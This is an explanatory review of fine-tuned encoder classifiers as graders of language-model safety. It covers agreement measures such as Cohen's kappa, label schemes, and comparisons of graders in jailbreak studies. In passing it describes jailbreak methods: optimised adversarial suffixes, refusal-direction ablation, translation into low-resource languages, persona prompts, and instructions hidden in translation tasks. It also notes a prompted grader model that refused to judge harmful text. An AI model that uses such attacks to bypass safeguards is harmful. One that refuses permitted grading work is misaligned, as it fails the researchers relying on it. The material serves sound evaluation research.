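# Fine-tuned encoder classifiers as a substitute for human safety ratings of language model outputs

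## What these classifiers are and how agreement with human raters is measured

Researchers commonly evaluate the safety of a large language model by sending it harmful requests and counting how many of its responses are unsafe. One evaluation can yield tens of thousands of responses, but a small team of people can label only a few thousand. Researchers can then train an encoder classifier, a small language model, on those labels and use it to label the rest.

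Two evaluations show how many responses can need a safety rating. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, which produced 24,640 responses. It also reworded every request in 20 ways (slang, translation, persuasion, ciphers and so on) and ran these versions on eight of the models, which added roughly 70,000 responses. Six of the paper's authors labelled 7,040 responses by hand. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) assembled 563,216 prompt-response pairs. A rater who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 9,000 hours to rate them all.

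Such an evaluation reports the harmful rate, which is the number of responses labelled unsafe divided by the number of all responses. When the prompts are jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), papers usually call it the attack success rate. In defining this rate, *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an ideal judge that is always right from the grader that researchers actually have. The published rate comes from the grader, so it includes the grader's errors. Researchers usually measure these errors by comparing the grader's labels with people's labels for the same responses.

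### How an encoder classifier works

The design goes back to BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (30,000 in BERT). It then adds a token at the front that stands for no word. If the input is a pair of texts, it also puts a separator between them. In safety grading, the pair can be the request and the response, so that the label depends on both.

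In the smaller BERT model, each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which twelve layers update in turn. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. An encoder uses the tokens on both sides, so the vector for "kill" in "kill the process" can reflect the word "process" and end up far from the vector for "kill" in a threat.

The model first learns from ordinary text by filling in gaps. This pretraining needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict a random 15% of tokens from the words around them. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a blank marker, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged, because the marker never appears when people later use the model. BERT's pretraining text was a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total.

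To make a classifier, researchers add one layer on top. It multiplies the final vector of the front token, C, by a matrix of weights W that has one row for each label:

z = C Wᵀ

The result is one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With z₁ as the score for "unsafe" and z₂ as the score for "safe", it gives

p(unsafe) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

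For example, if z₁ is 1.2 and z₂ is −0.4, the probability of "unsafe" is 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.67), or 0.83. For two labels, W adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers to the 110 million in the smaller BERT. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers using the labelled responses. Because nearly all of them are already pretrained, a few thousand labels can be enough to train a useful classifier.

The researchers then choose a threshold to turn the probability into a label. The response above counts as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 but safe at 0.9. Jeon and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training, and then used the best one.

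Chatbots use a different design, the decoder, in which each token can draw only on the tokens to its left. The model learns to predict the next token, which allows it to write text one token at a time. A decoder can also classify, most simply by writing the word "unsafe". Jeon and colleagues argue that an encoder is the natural choice because grading a response requires reading, not writing. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a decoder has also processed the whole exchange by the time it writes its verdict. However, a decoder cannot revise its representation of an early word in light of a later one.

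*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing encoders and decoders directly. Each encoder was paired with a decoder that had the same number of layers and was trained on the same data. They differed only in the direction of attention and in the training task (filling gaps or predicting the next token). The encoders did better at classification. An encoder with 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher than a decoder with 1 billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder was given extra training at filling gaps. However, MNLI tests general language understanding, and a decoder with 1 billion parameters is far smaller than the models that researchers now prompt to grade responses.

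### From RoBERTa to Ettin

A year after BERT, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) showed in *RoBERTa* that BERT's makers had stopped training too early. They kept the architecture but trained on ten times as much text, used larger batches, and hid a new random selection of words each time a passage was repeated. They also dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether two passages belonged together. The larger RoBERTa scored 90.2 on MNLI, against 86.6 for the larger BERT.

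RoBERTa became a common starting point for safety classifiers. One example is *GPTFuzz*, a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model that hubert233 shared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It was fine-tuned on hand-labelled responses, about 6,160 of them according to Ran and colleagues.

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which is a handicap for safety grading. Xie and colleagues let the models under test write up to 1,024 tokens, about twice BERT's limit, and the classifier's input also has to include the request. The usual remedy in classification is to cut off the end of the text. But a response may open with a warning that the request is unethical and then fulfil it, so a classifier that receives only the opening has little evidence of whether the response is harmful.

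The limit exists because ordinary self-attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) lets most tokens attend only to nearby tokens. A few chosen tokens still attend to the whole text, such as the extra token at the front in classification. Computation then grows in proportion to length. Longformer starts from RoBERTa's trained weights and accepts 4,096 tokens.

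Research on encoders slowed after that, as researchers turned to chatbots. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, found that many production systems still used the original BERT. Their replacement, ModernBERT, accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including computer code, which was scarce in older encoders' training data. Every third layer attends to the whole text, and the others attend to a window of 128 tokens. They also masked 30% of the tokens in pretraining, because later work had shown that BERT's 15% was too low.

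Warner and colleagues did not release the training data for ModernBERT. Weller and colleagues reproduced its training recipe with public data, and their Ettin models cover a much wider range of sizes. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, the Ettin encoder with 150 million parameters averages 88.9, compared with 88.4 for the ModernBERT model of similar size and 84.7 for the smaller BERT.

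| Model | Year | Parameters | Longest input in tokens | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110 million or 340 million | 512 | 16 GB |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | about 125 million or 355 million | 512 | 160 GB |
| Longformer | 2020 | RoBERTa's, plus extra attention weights | 4,096 | continues from RoBERTa |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 149 million or 395 million | 8,192 | 2 trillion tokens |
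| Ettin | 2025 | 17 million to 1 billion | about 8,000 | up to 2 trillion tokens |

Newer encoders mostly apply ModernBERT's design to other languages. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) follows its recipe at two model sizes, with context lengths of 512 and 8,192 tokens. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish encoder, describes the architecture as the de facto basis for such work and also lists mmBERT, a version for more than 1,800 languages. Researchers grading responses in languages other than English therefore have more encoders to start from than they had in 2023.

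### Other kinds of grader

Encoder classifiers are one way among others to rate the safety of model outputs. Ran and colleagues reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreed way of grading responses. Some teams had people read them, and the others used one or more of several automatic methods.

The simplest method is refusal-phrase matching, in which a program searches the response for phrases such as "I am sorry" and counts it as unsafe if it finds none. This needs almost no compute, and it accounted for 23.1% of the usage that Ran and colleagues recorded. However, it mislabels gibberish without an apology as unsafe and harmful instructions that follow an apology as safe.

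A fine-tuned decoder classifier is a text-generating model trained to write safety labels. The best-known early example, *Llama Guard* (2023), is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as RoBERTa-large.

A large-model grader is a general-purpose model that follows a written instruction and needs no training for the task. The instruction can be very short. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the grader gives a label and a reason. The label is "yes" if the response gives harmful, actionable help with the request and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with separate questions on whether the response declines the request and whether it contains usable harmful content.

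### Measuring agreement

Researchers check all these graders the same way. People and the grader label the same sample of responses, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels. Suppose the sample has 200 responses and people label 40 of them unsafe. A classifier flags 32 of those 40 and also 8 of the safe ones.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: unsafe | 32 | 8 | 40 |
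| Classifier: safe | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The common measures all come from these four counts. They treat the human reference label as the truth.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all responses with the right label | (32 + 152) / 200 = 92% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of truly unsafe responses that the classifier flags | 32 / 40 = 80% |
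| False positive rate | share of truly safe responses that the classifier flags | 8 / 160 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 for "unsafe" and the F1 for "safe" | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875 |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread because it can be high even when a classifier detects no unsafe responses. In the example, 160 of the 200 responses are safe, so a classifier that labelled every response safe would have 80% accuracy and zero recall. Some papers report the false negative rate, which is the share of unsafe responses that the classifier misses, or 1 minus recall (20% in the example).

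Precision and recall are equal here only because the classifier flags 40 responses and 40 are unsafe. Its 8 misses and 8 false alarms cancel out, so its estimate of the harmful rate, 20%, is also correct. If a lower threshold led it to flag 36 of the unsafe responses and 24 of the safe ones, recall would rise to 90%, precision would fall to 60%, and the estimated harmful rate would rise to 30%. For a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

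Cohen's kappa deals with the weakness of accuracy in another way, by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, which is the accuracy, 0.92. The chance agreement, pₑ, is what one would expect if the classifier and the people each kept to their own share of "unsafe" labels but handed them out at random. Both label 20% of the responses unsafe and 80% safe. They would agree on "unsafe" in 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of cases and on "safe" in 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so pₑ is 0.68. Then

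κ = (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75

The classifier has achieved three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The classifier that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0 because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.80. Kappa is negative when two raters disagree more than they would by chance. Swapping the classifier and the human rater leaves kappa unchanged but swaps precision and recall.

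Xie and colleagues compared graders using kappa. A small BERT model that they fine-tuned on 2,640 human labels reached 0.746 on the other 4,400, nearly the value in the example. The Claude grader in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* had a kappa of 0.86 with people on unsafe content. A widely used convention calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and higher ones "almost perfect", but these cut-offs are based on the opinion of the two statisticians who proposed them. Kappa also depends on how rare unsafe responses are in the sample, so values from different test sets are not strictly comparable. For more than two raters, researchers use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa. Jeon and colleagues used it for the seven automatic graders whose votes supplied their training labels.

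## Deciding what counts as an unsafe response

An encoder classifier learns whatever rule its training labels follow. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran ToxiGuardrail, a RoBERTa model that detects toxic language, on 1,040 responses to harmful requests. One of the researchers had read all 1,040 and labelled 48 as successful attacks. ToxiGuardrail flagged three responses, none among the 48. Most of the 48 gave harmful instructions without any toxic wording for the model to detect.

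Researchers have to define what counts as unsafe before they collect labels, and they need the same definition to check the finished classifier. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare the ideal judge to an expert who decides whether a response breaks a stated policy. An accuracy of 95% has no definite meaning without a written criterion, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom present one.

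Human raters need a written rule too. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave personal opinions, and its agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it surveys what people believe, and the second prescriptive, because it encodes one belief. A classifier meant to apply one criterion needs prescriptive labels.

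However, high agreement among raters does not make a rule good. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Raters would agree almost perfectly on which responses met this definition, but the labels would be useless for measuring safety.

### Refusal, compliance and harm

Whether a response counts as "unsafe" can depend on whether the model refused, whether it did what the user asked, or whether the output could cause harm. In the simplest exchanges, all three criteria lead to the same judgement. For example, a model that only declines to explain bomb-making has refused, has not complied and has done no harm. The criteria lead to different judgements for other responses, including several that Wan and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Do-Not-Answer*, found while labelling.

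| Response | Refused? | Did what was asked? | Could cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that insulting people is never a good idea, then offers strategies for it | In words | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees to a bomb-making request, then gives a recipe for a sauce | No | No | No |
| Says it would be happy to interpret a blood test, and nothing more | No | Only in words | No |
| Writes fake news about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false | No | Yes | Hardly |

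Responses to unsafe prompts that are neither refusals nor harmful are common enough to affect a reported rate. *WildGuard*, a safety classifier, labels refusal and harm separately. In one experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), it labelled only 62% of the non-refusing responses to unsafe prompts as harmful. The true share may be lower, because the harmful label also covered responses that only repeated the request or began to comply.

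### Four label schemes

Researchers have separated these questions in different ways. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) labelled ChatGPT's responses to jailbreak prompts. Wang and colleagues labelled six chatbots' responses to 939 risky questions. In *Latent Jailbreak*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hid a malicious instruction inside an ordinary task such as translation. Xie and colleagues labelled the responses in SORRY-Bench.

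| Dataset | Labels | Unsafe when cut to two classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | full refusal; partial refusal; partial compliance; full compliance | both kinds of compliance |
| Do-Not-Answer | declines; disputes the premise; gives both sides; answers with a disclaimer; cannot answer or is unsure; follows the instruction | follows the instruction |
| Latent Jailbreak | unsafe; safe and does the ordinary task; safe but does not do it | unsafe |
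| SORRY-Bench | fulfilment; refusal | fulfilment |

The two middle labels in GPTFUZZER, partial refusal and partial compliance, are for models that play along with a jailbreak. For example, a prompt might tell the model to act as a hacker and explain how to hack for money. A model that adopts the persona but recommends ethical hacking has partially refused, while one that teaches hacking but warns that it is illegal has partially complied. The two-class version discards the persona and the warning. This loses little because the content determines the harm in both cases. A bigger weakness is that none of the four labels fits gibberish or a compliant answer with nothing usable in it.

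Wang and colleagues treated the first five of their response types as generally harmless and the sixth as harmful. Their annotators also judged harm separately, and those judgments contradicted this rule for 26 responses, all from ChatGLM2 and Vicuna. In 13 of them the model followed the instruction harmlessly, as in the blood-test case. In the other 13 it declined or objected and then gave harmful content. The mismatches are a small share of all 5,634 responses, but their number is large relative to the 137 harmful responses those two models produced.

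Labeling responses only as safe or unsafe also doesn't show which kind of safe response a model gave. A flat refusal suits a request for help with a crime, while a health question may call for general advice and a disclaimer. Even six types were not always enough, because Llama 2 often declined, explained the risk and added information in the same response. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended allowing several labels per response.

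In Latent Jailbreak, a typical prompt asks the model to translate a sentence that reads "Write one toxic sentence about" some group. Annotators first decide whether the output is safe. A translation counts as safe because the model has not written the toxic sentence. If the output is safe, annotators then check whether the model followed the ordinary instruction, which in this example is to translate. With only the labels safe and unsafe, a correct translation and a refusal of the whole task would get the same label. For one type of prompt, 730 of ChatGPT's 743 safe responses did not follow the ordinary instruction.

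SORRY-Bench uses two classes from the start, fulfilment and refusal. A response counts as fulfilment if it has substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even if it also includes warnings or apologies. Everything else counts as refusal, including nonsense, a repetition of the request, and a bullet list that looks like help but resolves nothing. This rule handles empty answers well, but it also counts incompetence as refusal. When Xie and colleagues put the requests into ciphers, most models wrote nonsense and their fulfilment rates fell, but this drop is only weak evidence that the models were unwilling to help.

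A model can also fulfil a request without causing harm, because some requests in a test set are not harmful. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorted 390 SORRY-Bench requests and judged 296 clearly harmful. Another 29 were dual-use (with both legitimate and harmful uses), 33 were contrary only to policy, and 32 were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in another benchmark, where ten prompts were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

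Some newer schemes use three labels. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) divides responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses the labels refused, complied and unclear, the last for empty, off-topic or unintelligible responses. Collecting finer labels is safer even for a two-class classifier, because researchers can merge labels later but would have to reread the responses to split them.

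### Why a refusal detector is not a safety classifier

A classifier trained on refusal labels covers only the first of the three questions. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe can greatly overstate an attack's success when the attack makes models respond without helping. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and the responses back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% by refusal-phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7% by a large-model grader, the lowest. The grader followed the rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

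Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. A translation doesn't help anyone carry out the request, so these 31 responses alone show that the 96.0% from phrase matching is far too high. The phrase-matching criterion was also lenient, because one response without a refusal phrase, in any of four languages, counted as a success. The 2.7% from the large-model grader is not an established figure either, because they had not checked the grader against human labels.

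Phrase matching also misses harmful responses, including some that don't open with an apology. The standard list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 phrases, among them "never", "is not" and "I must", any of which can appear in a full set of harmful instructions. An encoder trained on careful refusal labels would avoid these mistakes, but it would still classify the translated request as unsafe, which would be correct by the criterion it was trained on.

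Changes in how developers train chatbots make refusal a still poorer guide. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within safety limits, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response earns a reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe partial answer can earn a high reward. Models trained in this way give more responses that neither refuse nor do harm, and a refusal detector counts every one of them as unsafe.

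### Eight graders on the same responses

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of criterion matters. They first reviewed the literature on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A search in June 2025 returned 433 papers, and 76 met their conditions. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the grading model. So in most of these papers, the criterion came with a dataset, classifier or grading prompt that someone else had made.

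They then compared different graders on the same responses. They put 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 and Llama 3 under two attacks, which gave 2,080 responses. One attack, GCG, appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, removes a component of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses and found 22 successful attacks against Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 against Llama 3 (5.0%).

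| Grader | Kappa with human labels | Missed, of 48 | False alarms | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 0.71 | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.69 | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
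| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |

OpenAI Moderation, a content-filtering service, made 80 errors, giving it an accuracy of 92%, but labelling every response safe would have scored 95%. Refusal-phrase matching did surprisingly well, given its failure on translated requests, because the GCG attack usually failed outright. All eight graders, including phrase matching, judged the attack unsuccessful on the same 918 responses, so each of these contained a refusal phrase. The graders disagreed on only 112 responses, but these included 39 of the 48 successful attacks.

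The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher attack success rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%. Only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels showed little difference between the models (p = 0.66). The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, of which 32 contained refusal phrases, mostly in answer to requests about bombs or weapons. It classifies the response without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can trigger a flag.

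Some of this disagreement comes from different criteria. For example, 23 of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses were misinformation, for which it has no category. Some of it is plain error, such as flagging refusals. The cutoff on a scale also matters. When Wan and colleagues counted only the top score on the 1–5 scale, instead of scores of 3 and above, the success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. Similar rules can also produce different labels. The HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o prompt both require an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, but their kappas were 0.65 and 0.81.

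The human labels come from one person, who wrote the rule after a pilot round, and another careful reader might have decided some cases differently. With only 48 successes, changing a few labels would change every kappa in the table. The experiment covers English requests from one dataset and two old models, and the GPT-4o prompts differ in more than one respect. Nobody labelled the responses from the second attack, though all eight graders gave it a far higher success rate than GCG. The review covers papers presented as red teaming, so its counts may not hold for all jailbreak research. Still, the central finding does not depend on human labels, because commonly used graders ranked two models in opposite orders on identical responses.

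### What a written criterion needs

A usable criterion specifies which of the three questions it answers and how much help counts as harm. OpenAI's threshold, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is "meaningful facilitation", which means that a response is unsafe if it would make harmful action materially easier. Under this threshold, a response can give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted, actionable guidance.

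The threshold can also vary with the severity of the request. Wan and colleagues counted a response to a request about weapons or hacking as unsafe if it agreed and gave steps, even if the steps would not fully work. For fake news or insults, they counted a response as unsafe only if the content would plausibly cause harm.

Most of the document should cover borderline cases, preferably with examples. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a numbered list of rules for such cases, and several of the other works include theirs.

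| Borderline response | Decision | Rule from |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer, then the harmful content requested | Unsafe | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*; *SomaliBench Eval*; Xie and colleagues |
| "I cannot help, but here are general principles" | Unsafe only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the request | *SomaliBench Eval* |
| A jailbreak persona with only mild content | Safe | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* |
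| Usable help that breaks off at the length limit | Unsafe | *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* |
| An obvious joke in answer to a fake-news request | Safe | Wan and colleagues |
| Repetitive or undecidable text | Separate label, kept in the total | *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* |

If undecidable responses stay in the total, the harmful rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100%. The criterion should also define the harmful rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating whether it is the share of responses that succeed or the share of requests with at least one success, because the second figure rises with more attempts per request.

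Raters should see the request as well as the response, and they need enough knowledge to judge the response. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who knows how to program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

A pilot shows where the rules are incomplete. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tried its criteria on 100 responses before applying them to more than 9,000. Röttger and colleagues advise treating each disagreement between raters as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that annotators should record which guideline they used for each label. If researchers later change the rule on parody, they can relabel only the responses labeled under it.

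## Choosing between a small classifier, a larger grader and a combination

Once researchers have a written criterion, they can put it in a prompt for a large model, or use it to label responses and train an encoder on the labels. They can also combine the two methods. In 2024, encoders were attractive mainly because they were cheap and fast. Large models have become much cheaper since then, so a prompted grader is now usually the easier choice for a single evaluation of moderate size. Encoders are still useful for very large or frequently repeated evaluations, for responses that must stay on the researchers' own computers, and as the first stage of a combined design.

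| Consideration | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted large-model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels needed | Usually a few thousand for training, plus some for checking | Only those for checking |
| Cost of each further response | Close to zero | Often a fraction of a cent |
| Change of criterion | Relabel and retrain | Edit the prompt |
| Same label on every run | Yes, with fixed weights | Mostly, until the provider changes the model |
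| Privacy | Responses stay in-house | Responses often go to another company |
| Long or difficult responses | Weaker | Stronger |

### The SORRY-Bench comparison

In 2024, Xie and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned graders on the same human labels. They collected 16 responses to each of 440 unsafe requests, eight to the original wording and eight to reworded versions. Six authors labelled the 7,040 responses in about 50 hours total, or 26 seconds per response. All six also labelled a shared set of 100 responses. The average kappa between pairs of authors was 0.905, so a grader is unlikely to score much higher.

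The training set contained six responses to each request (2,640 in total), and the test set contained the other ten (4,400 in total). The times below are for one pass over 440 responses. The local models ran on a single A100 graphics processor (GPU).

| Grader | Kappa | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.838 | 89.0% | 5.0% | 112 |
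| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.825 | 86.5% | 4.6% | 52 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 90.0% | 7.0% | 14 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.810 | 93.4% | 8.9% | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.808 | 83.9% | 4.4% | 10 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with six labelled examples | 0.796 | 79.4% | 3.0% | 270 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.789 | 79.6% | 3.5% | 260 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 0.749 | 72.0% | 2.1% | 1,200 |
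| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.746 | 87.8% | 10.4% | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 0.715 | 71.9% | 4.2% | 100 |
| WildGuard | 0.606 | 97.7% | 26.2% | 13 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.525 | 48.5% | 2.8% | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.390 | 63.7% | 22.6% | 12 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.373 | 65.9% | 25.5% | about 0 |

BERT-base's kappa was within 0.05 of GPT-4o's and twice that of refusal-phrase matching, and it took about 1/65 of GPT-4o's time. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend a small fine-tuned model over phrase matching when speed matters. For their own benchmark, they chose the fine-tuned Mistral, which agreed more closely with human ratings than BERT-base but took seven seconds longer per pass.

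BERT and GPT-4o had similar kappas but made different mistakes. BERT flagged more of the unsafe responses, but also three times as many of the safe ones. People labelled 30.4% of the responses as fulfilment. With that share and the error rates in the table, BERT's labels would give a harmful rate of about 34%, and GPT-4o's about 27%.

The comparison favours every fine-tuned grader, because the training and test sets share the same 440 requests. BERT trained on six labelled responses to each request, so it could learn what fulfilling that request looks like. WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier were not given these responses. BERT is most fairly compared with the version of GPT-4o that received the same six labelled responses as examples in its prompt, which scored 0.796 against BERT's 0.746.

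This overlap is harmless if researchers only want to grade new models on the same requests, as Xie and colleagues did. But the result doesn't show how well BERT would do on requests not in its training data.

Fine-tuning mattered more than size among the smaller models. Llama 3 8B had a kappa of 0.390 when prompted and 0.808 after fine-tuning. When Xie and colleagues asked it to reason first, its kappa fell to −0.51 because it often refused to judge harmful text, and they counted each refusal as a disagreement.

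Even the fine-tuned Mistral mislabelled some kinds of response. One response to a request for a website promoting anorexia was a bulleted plan for a site about healthy eating and exercise, and Mistral labelled it as fulfilment. Another response was a tweet calling climate change a hoax, which Mistral labelled as a refusal, possibly because a disclaimer followed the tweet.

### Results since 2024

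Large models still have an advantage in judging responses. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained encoders with 145 to 209 million parameters to detect unsafe content and personal data. They compared these with ready-made guard models, which are fine-tuned decoder classifiers with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The table gives F1 on unsafe content for two of the encoders and four of the guard models. Aegis 2.0 and the multilingual PolyGuard are sets of labelled prompts and responses.

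| Model | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard (single encoder) | 147 million | 80.2 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 48.5 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 79.8 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 71.5 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 54.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.5 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 8 billion | 86.3 | 85.4 | 57.5 | 64.4 |
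| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |

On Aegis 2.0, the best guard model leads the best encoder by about 6 points on prompts and 10 on responses. On PolyGuard, the gaps are 14 and 20 points. Size doesn't fully explain these gaps, since Omni beats Llama Guard 4 in all four columns with about a sixtieth of the parameters. Training limited the encoders' inputs to 384 tokens, which is short for a response, and a longer limit might close some of the gap. But the encoders' training data included the training portion of Aegis 2.0, which should have helped them on that test.

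These are all general-purpose classifiers. A research team that has labelled responses by its own criterion is closer to the position of Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) in *RedTWIZ*. They took part in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where teams try to make coding assistants produce malicious code over several turns of conversation. They had 1,448 examples labelled for malicious code and kept 10% for testing.

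| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flagged for every 100 truly malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned encoder | 0.750 | 0.941 | 0.835 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned decoder | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.625 | 0.988 | 0.765 | 158 |

CodeBERT, an encoder pretrained on large amounts of source code, had the highest F1, and a ModernBERT classifier was close behind at 0.825. For the contest, Horal and colleagues instead chose the fine-tuned Llama for its precision. Their system chose its next attack based on which earlier ones had worked, so false alarms would have misdirected it.

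The last column, recall divided by precision, is more relevant to someone measuring a harmful rate. On these data, CodeBERT would overstate the rate by a quarter and the fine-tuned Llama would understate it by 15%. The test set had only about 145 examples, so the difference in F1 between these two could easily be due to chance. Horal and colleagues also give only one result per model, and a higher threshold would probably have reduced CodeBERT's false alarms.

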